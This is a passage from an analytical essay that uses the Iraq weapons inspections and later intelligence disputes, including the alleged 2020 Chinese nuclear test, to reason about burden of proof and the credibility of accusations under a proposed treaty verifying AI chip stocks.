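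The amount unaccounted for equals the amount left if the records of use and destruction are perfect. If a state has destroyed all 1,000 of its shells but can prove the destruction of only 400, then 600 are unaccounted for and none are left. The amount left can also be larger than the amount unaccounted for, if the state produced more than anyone knows.

The largest gap in Iraq's chemical weapons accounts shows how much could depend on one document. Iraq had declared that its air force used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran in the 1980s. In 1998 an inspector found a paper in a safe at air force headquarters that recorded only 13,000. Blix told the Security Council that the other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent (Blix 2003, *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*). If the paper had left out a third of the bombs dropped, there would be no missing agent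 to explain. In his next report, Blix warned governments not to conclude that the agent existed, though he did not rule it out (Blix 2003, *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*).

Other gaps came more directly from the events of 1991. The report of the Iraq Inquiry notes earlier inspectors could not account for about 16,000 empty munitions and 550 filled with mustard agent, mainly because Iraq had destroyed so much on its own.

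Suspicion was reasonable, because some of Iraq's explanations were false. Iraq said that 15 missile warheads had arrived at Nibai on 8 July 1991 and that it destroyed them there the next day, and it produced a document to support this. UNSCOM, the UN body that inspected Iraq until 1998, had an aerial photograph of Nibai from 9 July that showed no warheads and no sign of destruction. In its 2002 declaration, Iraq resubmitted an old document without the table that recorded its import of 650 kilograms of material for growing bacteria, enough to produce about 5,000 litres of anthrax. Somebody had renumbered the pages, and Blix thought the omission looked deliberate. But other Iraqi accounts turned out to be correct, and a state that lies about how or when it got rid of something may still have got rid of it.

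Blix had also assumed that the Iraqis kept good records, so he became suspicious when the figures did not match. He later decided that their record-keeping was worse than he had thought, especially at the end of the Gulf War, when they buried things in a hurry without recording them.

Governments then did what Blix had warned against. He told the inquiry that the British government's September 2002 dossier relied heavily on UNSCOM's lists of unresolved questions but stated that the weapons existed. At the time he found this plausible and hoped the British had evidence he had not seen. He privately believed that Iraq still had weapons, probably including anthrax. He would not say so officially, because that was not his job and the case for anthrax relied partly on a CIA document that the agency refused to show him.

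American analysts made a similar mistake. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) says it was reasonable for them to start from the hypothesis that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden whole programmes and failed to account for its stocks. Its nuclear work before 1991 had also been far more advanced than American agencies had thought, and they did not want to underestimate Iraq again. But over time the hypothesis became a presumption, and analysts began to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons. Some treated contrary evidence as more proof of Iraqi deception.

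Iraq asked for the presumption of innocence. Blix answered that he presumed neither guilt nor innocence, and that Iraq was better placed than he was to find evidence. It had budgets, import records and the people who had done the work. Iraq at first named about 400 people from its past programmes, though UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500. In February 2003 it supplied the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons, and it dug up one of the sites where it had blown up bombs. Inspectors pieced the fragments together and concluded that Iraq's account of that site was fairly accurate. The invasion began before they could interview more than a handful of the people on Iraq's lists.

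### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, and obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way there. The CIA concluded that the tubes were probably rotors for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and the tubes were the main evidence for this. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear specialists, thought the tubes were for rockets.

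The tubes were for an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, with a casing of the same alloy and dimensions. The US Army analysts whose advice strengthened the CIA's view did not know those dimensions, or the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. A CIA officer suggested finding out the Medusa's specifications, but in early September 2002 the agency turned the idea down because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

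Other details should have raised doubts. The WMD Commission reports that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges with rotors of this size to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Iraq was buying enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, and the Department of Energy pointed out that no country with a secret programme had ever run so many. The joint estimate treated the price of up to $17.50 a tube as suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted the department $19.27 for a less precise version.

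When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA and the Army analysts called this a cover story. Inspectors could test Iraq's explanation because they had access to Iraqi design drawings, purchase records, committee minutes and engineers. IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the tubes were unlikely to have been meant for centrifuges (*The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*). The unusually strict specifications came from years of failed attempts to copy the rocket, during which successive committees changed the design.

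The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led mission that searched for weapons after the invasion, also found that rockets were the best explanation. It found it odd that, shortly before the war, Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories for these rockets while still trying to buy very precise ones abroad. The group attributed this largely to bureaucracy and to engineers' fear of their superiors. Foreign analysts would have had little chance of guessing that, and a chip buyer's strange order could have a similarly mundane explanation.

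The Department of Energy still agreed with most of the other agencies that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It gave different reasons, including reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. Anyone who counted the agencies that supported the conclusion would have missed how little they agreed about the evidence.

### Curveball and the Niger documents

The claim that Iraq had biological weapons factories mounted on lorries came almost entirely from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. The WMD Commission concluded that he had made it up. The Defense Department's collectors passed on his reports without vetting him, and CIA analysts relied on them too heavily because they matched what the analysts already believed. German intelligence also had doubts, according to Kelley's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*. By the time Powell presented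 the case to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, serious doubts had emerged inside the American agencies too, but nobody told him. His speech also included a claim from another source whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had discredited almost a year earlier, but the agency had never recalled the report.

Inspectors could not question Curveball, so they looked for sites where mobile factories might connect to water or power. They found no factories, but this was weak evidence that none existed, because the vehicles could have been anywhere in the country. In mid-February, Blix was still considering ways to watch lorry traffic. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that the mobile factories had existed.

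The claim about Niger rested partly on documents that described a sale of uranium to Iraq. Inspectors compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government, checking the format, contents and signatures, and ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were not authentic. Kelley, who was an IAEA inspector in Iraq at the time, writes that the team leader needed only hours to show that they were crude forgeries. By then President Bush had mentioned the uranium claim in his State of the Union address.

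Accounts differ on why the inspectors had not seen the documents sooner. Kelley says that the United States held them back for months, until someone in the State Department passed them on unofficially. The CIA memo *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), written four days after ElBaradei's report, says the United States provided them in February at the IAEA's request and warned that they might not be genuine. The memo does not dispute that they were false.

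The British government stood by its claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger, saying the claim was based on other sources. The chairman of the Iraq Inquiry reminded Blix that an earlier British review had accepted this. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. It did find a record that a Ugandan businessman had offered uranium to an Iraqi embassy in 2001, but the embassy appears to have turned him down.

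### What inspectors found at the suggested sites

Governments suggested about 100 places for Blix's inspectors to look. The inspectors had time to visit about 30 and found no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. Blix had expected better, since governments so sure that the weapons existed ought to have known something about where they were.

The leads were still better than chance at finding things Iraq had hidden. Britain supplied intelligence on 19 sites, according to the Iraq Inquiry, and inspectors visited seven, examined part of an eighth and used ground-penetrating radar at a ninth. By 12 February the inspectors had made three finds, two from British leads and one from more than 500 other inspections. Blix recalled that British tips had probably led to the documents in the scientist's home and to some illegally imported missile engines. He thought the British were too proud of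 their success rate, because none of these finds was a weapon of mass destruction. The British sources seem to have known something about what Iraq was concealing, but their information did not support their government's accusation.

A British intelligence update from the same day said that inspections should continue in the expectation of "a find or a solid refusal of entry". It did not mention the possibility that Iraq might let the inspectors in and have nothing to hide. Iraq never refused the inspectors entry in 2002 or 2003.

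Visits also exposed mistakes in reading satellite images. Powell had shown the Council pictures of lorries at a munitions depot. Analysts took the lorries for decontamination vehicles helping to remove chemical weapons before an inspection. Blix pointed out that the two images were taken weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could have been routine. Elsewhere, inspectors following intelligence leads had found that Iraq was moving ordinary weapons. Kelley gives the example of Al Furat, a former centrifuge site that Bush had presented as a sign of renewed nuclear work. Inspectors had been inside and knew that Iraq now repaired anti-aircraft missiles there.

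On 20 February Blix told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that intelligence had led to results of any kind at only three sites. He still tended to think Iraq had weapons, but perhaps not many, and he asked whether it would not be paradoxical to invade with 250,000 men and find very little. Blair replied that the intelligence was clear, according to the Iraq Inquiry.

More inspections could not have settled every question. *Blix Says U.N. Weapons Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War* (Aita, 2003) counts more than 730 inspections at 411 sites. Yet Blix said in his last report to the Council that the list of items unaccounted for was as long as before (*Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, 2003). An inspector who finds an empty building learns something about that building but still lacks the missing record of what happened to a shell in 1991.

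### What the inquiries concluded

The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. It found a few old munitions but no stockpile, no biological weapons and no nuclear weapons programme after 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein meant to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended, though it found no formal written plan. The accusers were therefore partly right about his intentions and about his missiles, some of which flew further than the UN allowed.

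The WMD Commission blamed poor collection, a failure to test sources, and assessments that did not make clear how thin the evidence was. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, and the analysts all denied that it had. But, as Time's *No Holds Barred* noted, the commission did not examine whether senior officials had exaggerated what they were told. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that, without that examination, nobody could tell whether the agencies had been pushed too little or too much.

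Kelley describes less direct pressure. He says a contact at the American mission in Vienna advised him to stop sending his findings to Washington because people there did not want to hear them, and he thinks officials at every level learned what news their superiors would welcome. This is one man's recollection, and he is defending his colleagues' record. But a commission would find no order behind this kind of pressure, and an analyst might honestly deny having felt it.

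In Britain, a review led by Lord Butler found in July 2004 "no evidence of deliberate distortion or of culpable negligence" in the government's dossier, according to DW's *Report Clears Blair, Assails British Intelligence* (2004). A summary published with the review, in *Statement by Lord Butler*, adds that the government had pushed the intelligence to its "outer limits". It also says that the British agencies had relied too much on Iraqi dissidents and had since withdrawn important reports from agents as unreliable. RFE/RL (2004) quotes the review as criticising the dossier's language for suggesting "fuller and firmer intelligence than was the case". The review also said the dossier should have left out its best-known claim, that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes.

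These findings clear the British government of deliberate distortion, but they give other governments little reason to trust the next dossier. Readers abroad would see only the confident final text, so they couldn't tell whether someone had invented the evidence or just left out the caveats.

### Did Iraq ruin later accusations?

There is some evidence that trust in American and British intelligence fell after Iraq. In a Pew survey of March 2004, large majorities in France and Germany thought that American and British leaders had lied about Iraq's weapons. This does not show that nobody believed the two countries' intelligence afterwards, as people often say, because someone who doubted those leaders about Iraq could still believe a later accusation. People can also reject an accusation, or refuse to act on it, for many other reasons.

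The British vote on Syria is the clearest case for the claim. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. On 29 August, the House of Commons rejected the government's motion on a military response by 285 votes to 272. David Cameron, the prime minister, told MPs that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion.

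But the vote was about using force, and an MP could accept the intelligence and still oppose that. The House also rejected the Labour opposition's alternative text, which left open military action if there was compelling evidence. A CNN poll of Americans the following month better separates belief in the accusation from support for force. About eight in ten believed the Syrian government had used chemical weapons, while about six in ten did not want Congress to authorise a strike, so at least four in ten must have believed the accusation and still opposed a strike. Many of them may have been thinking of the Iraq war, but as a war that went badly rather than as an intelligence failure. Britons may have been more sceptical of the accusation than Americans.

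The 2007 American estimate on Iran is a different kind of test because it weakened the accusation. The agencies said with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. Opponents of a war with Iran welcomed the judgement, although the same agencies had been wrong about Iraq. Israeli officials disputed it. President Bush later wrote that he had wondered whether the agencies were underestimating Iran because they were trying so hard not to repeat their mistake in Iraq. Much of the reaction seems to have depended on whether people liked the conclusion. In 2015 the IAEA assessed that Iran's coordinated weapons effort had lasted until the end of 2003, which supports the estimate's main point.

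From November 2021 the United States warned that Russia might soon invade Ukraine, and it supported the warning with unusually detailed intelligence. At a State Department briefing in February 2022, a reporter asked for proof of an alleged Russian plot and reminded the spokesman of the claims about Iraq's weapons. Two weeks later Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged such doubts at the Security Council, where Powell had spoken in 2003. Russia invaded on 24 February.

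The French and German governments had doubted that Russia would attempt a full invasion of Ukraine, but Iraq was probably not the main reason. Commercial satellite images showed Russian troops massed near the border, and nobody seriously disputed that they were there. The disagreement was over what Vladimir Putin would do with them. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would be too costly for Russia. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had a different reason to play down the warnings in public, which was that panic would hurt the economy. The American agencies correctly predicted the invasion, but they also expected that Kyiv might fall within days, and it did not.

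Since 2003, international bodies have also continued to act on accusations that began with intelligence. The IAEA's Board has found Syria and Iran in non-compliance, and NATO's members backed the American accusation about Russia's 9M729 missile. In the two IAEA cases, though, inspectors had collected their own samples, which probably reassured governments that would not have voted for the findings based on American or Israeli claims alone.

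A few cases cannot show how audiences would have reacted if the Iraq war had never happened. North Korea accused the United States of forging evidence long before 2003, so an accused state does not need Iraq as an excuse. Iraq most likely raised the amount of evidence people want, especially when the accuser is asking them to support a war. The success in Ukraine may not lower that amount much for accusations about chips. An accusation about an undeclared cluster would concern something outsiders could not see, as in Iraq, and no invasion would follow a few weeks later to prove the accuser right.

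### The burden of proof for missing chips

In the earlier example, a country's register lists 40,000 fewer chips than manufacturers sold there. Before anyone proposed a treaty, its companies might have scrapped 25,000 of the missing chips and sold the rest abroad. If the recyclers shredded the circuit boards and the dealers didn't record serial numbers, the declaration would be complete but the state couldn't prove it. A rival that treated the 40,000 chips as a hidden stock would be repeating the mistake made over Iraq, but if it accepted the explanation without evidence, any state that was hiding chips could use the same excuse.

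Ordinary breakage alone could produce a gap of this size. If 3 per cent of chips failed each year, which is an invented rate, about 57,000 of the 500,000 chips sold would have failed after four years. The verifying body still could not ignore every gap smaller than the expected losses, because 40,000 H100s in one place could reach the draft treaty's training limit in well under a day.

Blix answered Iraq that he presumed neither guilt nor innocence. That is a sensible rule for inspectors, but it does not settle what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. The parties to a chip agreement would have to decide that before anyone files a declaration, while none of them knows whose records will turn out to be bad.

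One solution is to separate the duty to explain a gap from the penalty for not explaining it. The declaring state should have to produce evidence first, because it can search its companies' files and question their staff. If it failed to do so, the verifying body would gain the right to more records, interviews and inspections. A finding that the state had hidden chips would need evidence that they still existed. The body could also find a state in violation for refusing access, as the IAEA's Board did with North Korea, without claiming to know what inspectors would have found.

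The agreement should also list what will count as evidence of what happened to chips that disappeared before it took effect. A recycler's receipts, a foreign buyer's import records or a manufacturer's records of faulty chips returned under warranty could each explain part of a gap. None is conclusive, and a determined state could forge some of them, so the body would want to check a sample with the other company involved.

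Physical remains would be better evidence. Bomb fragments buried for more than a decade supported Iraq's account, but inspectors doubted that they could ever measure the anthrax and chemicals Iraq said it had poured away. Similarly, a dead chip in a storeroom can be checked by its serial number, while a shredded one is harder to verify. The draft treaty's rule on certifying destroyed chips can't help with those scrapped before the treaty takes effect. Governments that think they may one day sign such an agreement could ask companies now to keep their dead chips, or at least to photograph the serial numbers before shredding the chips.

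States would also need a chance to correct their declarations without punishment. Iraq had a month to prepare its declaration, and anything it added later would have looked like an admission that it had hidden something. The draft treaty allows 120 days, which is still short for a country where thousands of private companies may own chips. If a late correction counted as proof of cheating, an official who discovered 3,000 forgotten chips after the deadline would have good reason not to report them.

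## Why states distrust a rival's intelligence

In the earlier example, a government thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a state was hiding 10,000 chips, and a report from its informant raised that estimate to 53 per cent. Other governments would hear about the report only from that government, which might have its own reasons for making the accusation. The United States, for example, might want to justify tighter chip controls on China or to excuse an undeclared cluster of its own. An inspection would also disrupt a rival's work and give foreigners a look inside its data centre.

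### The same tip from a rival

The informant's government put the chance of receiving the report at 30 per cent if the cluster existed and 3 per cent if it didn't. Suppose the accuser is the United States, and a neutral government such as Brazil's accepts the 30 per cent. But Brazil thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the Americans would make this accusation against an innocent state, 3 per cent through honest mistakes and 12 per cent through invention or exaggeration. Among 1,000 states in the same position, 30 of the 100 with a cluster would be accused, and so would 135 of the 900 without one. Only 30 of the 165 accusations would be true, so Brazil would put the chance that the cluster exists at about 18 per cent.

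The likelihood ratio has fallen from 10 to 2. To bring Brazil up to 53 per cent, the Americans would need further evidence that was five times as likely if the cluster existed as if it did not. If both governments used the earlier threshold of 20 per cent for requesting an inspection, the United States would want one and Brazil would not.

Neither has made a mistake. American officials may know that they invented nothing, but they can't prove it by saying so, because dishonest officials would say the same. The gap widens if governments also start with different suspicions. A government friendly to the accused state that first put the chance of guilt at 5 per cent, and the chance of a false accusation at 25 per cent, would raise its estimate of guilt only to 6 per cent.

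The accused government usually knows whether it built the cluster, so it mainly learns from the accusation what its rival knows or wants. The exception is a cluster that a private company has hidden from its own government. Beijing could learn about such a cluster from an American tip, and it could easily send its own officials to the address, however much it distrusted Washington.

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it has no direct consequences for the sender and the receiver can't verify it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing, as when a driver signals a left turn. In the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, messages can convey less as the two sides' interests diverge, until they convey nothing. If the United States would gain from an inspection of a Chinese data centre whether or not it held undeclared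 chips, it would make the accusation in both cases, so the accusation would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Most remedies for distrust are meant to let the receiver check messages or to leave the sender worse off for sending a false one.

### How American spies used UNSCOM

States also fear that a rival will use verification as cover for espionage. The United States gave them good reason in the 1990s, when its intelligence agencies eavesdropped on Iraq through UNSCOM.

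UNSCOM had concluded that Iraq was concealing banned weapons, and that the security forces hiding them also protected Saddam Hussein. The forces used the same coded radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for hidden weapons would also learn about Saddam's security. Rolf Ekeus, then UNSCOM's chairman, told members of the Security Council about this overlap in early 1997.

A Washington Post article from January 1999, which Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, explained the operation. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, had asked Israeli intelligence to supply commercial radio scanners, and Ekeus approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried them around Iraq, at first in backpacks, according to TIME. The scanners recorded warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were coming, with instructions to hide things. The recordings were no help during the visits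 because analysts abroad had to decode them first, but they showed how Iraq organised its concealment.

In March 1998 the United States took over the interception and installed automatic equipment that sent the intercepts to the National Security Agency, its signals intelligence service. Israel had provided complete transcripts, but the United States provided partial ones, and only to UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy. UNSCOM could not tell what was missing, and some of its officials became so suspicious that the United States arranged for them to inspect the raw material.

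American newspapers revealed the arrangement on 6 January 1999. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, they reported that the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq the month before. American officials had denied using the intelligence for their own purposes, but now confirmed that they had kept some of it. They said that UNSCOM had asked for the eavesdropping, and that any extra intelligence was a bonus that had proved to be of little value.

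The Post reported a second operation in March. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes how American technicians installed a video link for UNSCOM's cameras in 1996 and allegedly hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The operation had nothing to do with banned weapons, and the Post's sources said UNSCOM did not know about it. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* would not comment on whether UNSCOM had known, but said everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM's work.

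Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998 and the remaining monitoring in October, so these revelations did not stop the inspections, but they made it harder for UNSCOM to return. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished. A UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. The Security Council later replaced UNSCOM with the body that Hans Blix led. FAIR, an American media-criticism group, quotes a New York Times reporter's explanation that Saddam Hussein had called the old commission an American spy operation and refused to deal with it. FAIR complains that the reporter treated this as a mere accusation, when American newspapers had established much of it as fact.

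Inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years. The spying probably explains only part of that, since Iraq also refused to discuss their return until the UN lifted sanctions.

The scanners may be a more worrying precedent for a chip agreement than the hidden antennas. UNSCOM's chairman had approved them for a legitimate purpose, and they still collected information useful to American spies. A device that monitored a data centre's network for banned training might also be able to copy military files from the same machines. Chinese and American officials would each have to assume that a device made by the other country could do both.

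### Russia's objections in Vienna

Russia made the related complaint that rivals could influence IAEA inspections by choosing what to tell the inspectors. Under the Agency's older system, the number of inspections depended on the type of facility and the amount of nuclear material in it, so two countries with identical reactors could expect the same treatment. The newer "state-level concept" adjusts inspections to each country using everything the Agency knows, including what other governments have told it.

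Russia pressed its objections from 2012. Its ambassador Berdennikov (2014) set them out at a symposium in Vienna in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*. He said interested parties would supply false allegations to put pressure on a state. He also thought intelligence services might use the Agency to check their own information, in effect turning its Department of Safeguards "into their branch". He wanted the Agency to disclose the origin of any information that did not come from its own inspections, to defend that information in open discussion at the Board, and to accept information from third parties only if they provided it officially and openly.

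The Agency held seven rounds of consultations in 2014 and then issued a report of more than 60 pages. According to Berdennikov, the Agency gave assurances that the concept created no new rights or obligations, that political considerations would play no part, and that accounting for nuclear material would remain at the core of its work. It did not accept the Russian demand on sources, so its staff would still decide which information to use. The Agency's member states then adopted a resolution calling for the Agency to consult closely with each state and get its agreement on practical arrangements for inspections. Berdennikov welcomed this but said more work was needed.

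In *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, a speech given in Moscow, Hibbs (2014) said that Russia's questions were good and that the Agency had to answer them. He also saw political motives behind them. Putin had told his ambassadors in July 2012 to defend Russia's interests more vigorously, and Russian diplomats knew that many of the officials redesigning the system had come from American laboratories and agencies. But Russia had itself given the Agency information about other states when it suited Russian interests. It reported on South Africa's nuclear weapons work in the early 1990s, and in 2002 it provided information that cast doubt on American claims about Iraq.

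Russia's 2014 rule would exclude most human intelligence, because few governments would reveal an informant to a board of 35 states. Its more recent standard is easier to meet. *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, delivered at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, says that the Agency may rely only on information whose credibility it is prepared to defend in open debate, but does not repeat the demand to disclose where the information came from. The Agency could meet this standard with particles that its own inspectors had collected, without revealing who suggested inspecting the building. It would have much more trouble defending an allegation that rested on foreign documents alone.

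Some experts outside Russia share this concern. *IAEA Safeguards*, a paper by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues from a dialogue between Russian and American experts, argues that the Agency's credibility depends on clear procedures that lead to impartial and technically sound conclusions.

### The alleged Chinese nuclear test

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a chip agreement, are now in a dispute of this kind over nuclear testing. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Both countries have signed the treaty but neither has ratified it. DiNanno also said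 China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had hidden its tests by "decoupling", or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock waves.

The organisation set up to verify the treaty runs a worldwide network of sensors. On the day of the accusation, its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network had detected no event that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that it could detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*).

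China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said that the first part of that statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). He also said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

On 17 February, American officials said the explosion had produced a seismic signal of about magnitude 2.75. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that a remote station in Kazakhstan recorded it. Floyd (2026) then confirmed that his network had registered two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and he said this data alone could not establish their cause. Their estimated positions are about 60 kilometres apart, which suggests that such faint signals are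 hard to locate.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, analysed the signal independently. Liang reports that it found a pattern consistent with an explosion but warned that an earthquake can look similar, especially when the data come from one good station. It could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign in satellite images of a test on that date. When the Polish Institute of International Affairs published *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* on 17 February 2026, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation.

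Li's argument overstates what the sensors could show. Liang cites an American scientific report estimating that decoupling in rock makes an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A decoupled explosion of 300 tonnes would therefore look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes, and the network would probably not have identified it as a nuclear test. Floyd's first statement is to be expected if China did test in this way, so it hardly changes the odds that China did. But the accusation is also hard to disprove, because it includes an explanation for the missing evidence, and the faint signal supports it only weakly.

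The claim that the accusation was a pretext is harder to dismiss. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he described the alleged Chinese tests. A neutral government should therefore think a false accusation more likely. But this doesn't show that the accusation was false, since a government that really believed China was testing would also want to test. The State Department had already expressed concerns about Chinese testing in August 2019, so it did not invent the suspicion to suit the 2025 announcement.

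The treaty provides for further verification in disputed cases, but Floyd points out that states can use it only once the treaty is in force. That requires nine more ratifications, including those of the accuser and the accused.

Говорит Москва's *WSJ*, a Russian radio station's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes continuing private talks between the two governments in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The United States pressed China about the tests, China denied them, and the two sides discussed new ways to verify each other's activities. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). The United States has not published evidence that settles what happened in 2020.

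### Making an accusation easier to believe

One remedy is for the verifying body to use a tip only as a lead and base its findings on what its own staff collect. Brazil could then ignore whether the Americans were honest. But the accuser would still influence where inspectors went, which is what Russia feared. If the body visited several randomly chosen sites along with the one in the tip, the accuser would have less influence and the accused would find it harder to identify the source. Using tips only as leads would work less well for chips, because they leave so little evidence for inspectors to collect.

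Another remedy is to require support from several states, though how much this adds depends on which states they are. Suppose that after the American accusation Brazil puts the chance of a cluster at 18 per cent. If a close American ally would back the accusation 80 per cent of the time when it was true and 60 per cent of the time when it was false, its support would raise the chance only to 23 per cent. A state friendly to China might back a true accusation only 20 per cent of the time, but a false one just 2 per cent of the time, so its support would raise the chance to 69 per cent. A rule that only counted supporters would treat the two states alike. A better rule would require support from at least one state outside the accuser's alliances, although such a state might refuse for political reasons even if it was convinced.

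Neutral sensors avoid the problem of motive. The test-ban network was recording before anyone made the accusation, and its operators had already stated the size of explosion it could detect. A body overseeing chip declarations could similarly buy and archive satellite images of every member's territory at regular intervals. When a state named a suspected site, the body could check past images, which neither side had chosen, for new chillers or power lines. The archive would be of little use for finding small clusters, just as the test-ban network is of little use for detecting small nuclear tests.

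The accuser can also show its evidence to the accused to give an innocent state the chance to answer, which Iran said it was denied. Specific evidence also helps outsiders check the accusation. Once American officials had given a time and a magnitude, Floyd and NORSAR could compare the claim with their own records. A liar takes a risk by giving such details, so they make an accusation more credible even before anyone checks them. For chips, the best details would be ones that outsiders can check and hundreds of insiders know, such as the month a building got a new power supply.

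The last remedy is to make false accusations costly, so that they are no longer cheap talk. Suppose exposing a real cluster is worth 100 points to the accuser, harassing a rival with a false accusation is worth 20, and the accuser loses P points whenever inspectors find nothing. All these numbers are invented. A government that knows it is lying expects inspectors to find nothing, so any penalty above 20 deters it. An honest government that puts the chance of a cluster at 53 per cent will still make the accusation if

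0.53 × 100 > 0.47 × P,

which means any penalty below about 113. A penalty of 50 would therefore stop the liar without silencing the honest government.

This depends on inspectors arriving quickly. If 80 per cent of guilty owners could empty the building first, the chance that inspectors would find something after an honest government's accusation would drop to about 11 per cent, and that government would stay silent if the penalty were above about 12. No penalty could then deter the lying government without also silencing the honest one. The parties could instead punish only accusations that the verifying body found to be deliberately invented, but it could rarely prove that, because even a government that passes on a forged document may have believed it.

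### An American declaration seen from Beijing

China would have as much reason to question an American declaration as the United States would have to question a Chinese one. The United States would probably declare far more chips, so ordinary errors would leave a larger gap. If it declared 10 million and its records were wrong by 2 per cent, 200,000 chips would be in doubt. A Chinese analyst might think a gap that size could hide a secret military project, even if an American official put it down to careless bookkeeping.

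China would also find an American register harder to check, because the sales records would come from Nvidia, an American company. American military and intelligence agencies would probably resist declaring some of their clusters in detail. Chinese officials would also remember that Washington denied using UNSCOM's intercepts for its own purposes until newspapers exposed it.

Chinese intelligence would have the same difficulty persuading others if it found an undeclared American cluster. If Beijing reported 20,000 undeclared chips at an air force base in Nevada, American officials might suspect that it wanted inspectors on the base for other reasons, and the FBI would start looking for its source. American allies might put the chance of a false Chinese accusation well above 15 per cent. A stolen Nvidia sales file might be accurate, but China could not show it without admitting to the theft.

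Scher and colleagues expect this distrust, so their draft supports separate American and Chinese verification. Each government would then act on evidence it had collected itself and had reason to trust. That may be enough to decide whether to stay in the agreement, but it is not enough to secure an inspection, which the accused government could block under the draft, or to persuade other countries to impose sanctions.

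Reciprocal visits might reduce suspicion of spying, because each side would run the same risk. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) summarises a CNN report that American and Chinese officials have discussed such visits, including to American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and that China raised the idea first. 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) adds that the talks also covered test sites but were informal and at an early stage, and that Reuters could not confirm the report. Similar visits to AI data centres would let technicians from both countries agree on what equipment inspectors may carry, but would reveal little about undeclared clusters unless the visitors could choose some of the sites.

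## Open-source analysts as challengers

A country such as Brazil could better judge an American accusation if someone other than the United States checked it. Journalists, research groups and amateurs can sometimes do this using public material. Even experts in the accused country can repeat their work, and publishing it doesn't expose any informants.

In the earlier example, an American accusation led Brazil to put the chance of a hidden cluster at 18 per cent. Suppose a research group then studies the address and reports signs of a data centre. If Brazil thinks the group would report such signs 45 per cent of the time when there was a cluster and 3 per cent of the time when there wasn't, its estimate should rise to 77 per cent. But Brazil might suspect that American officials gave the group its evidence, and so expect the group to back 60 per cent of true accusations and 30 per cent of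 false ones. In that case, the estimate should rise only to 31 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the group's report is much stronger evidence if the group is independent of the accuser.

### A serial number in Shanghai

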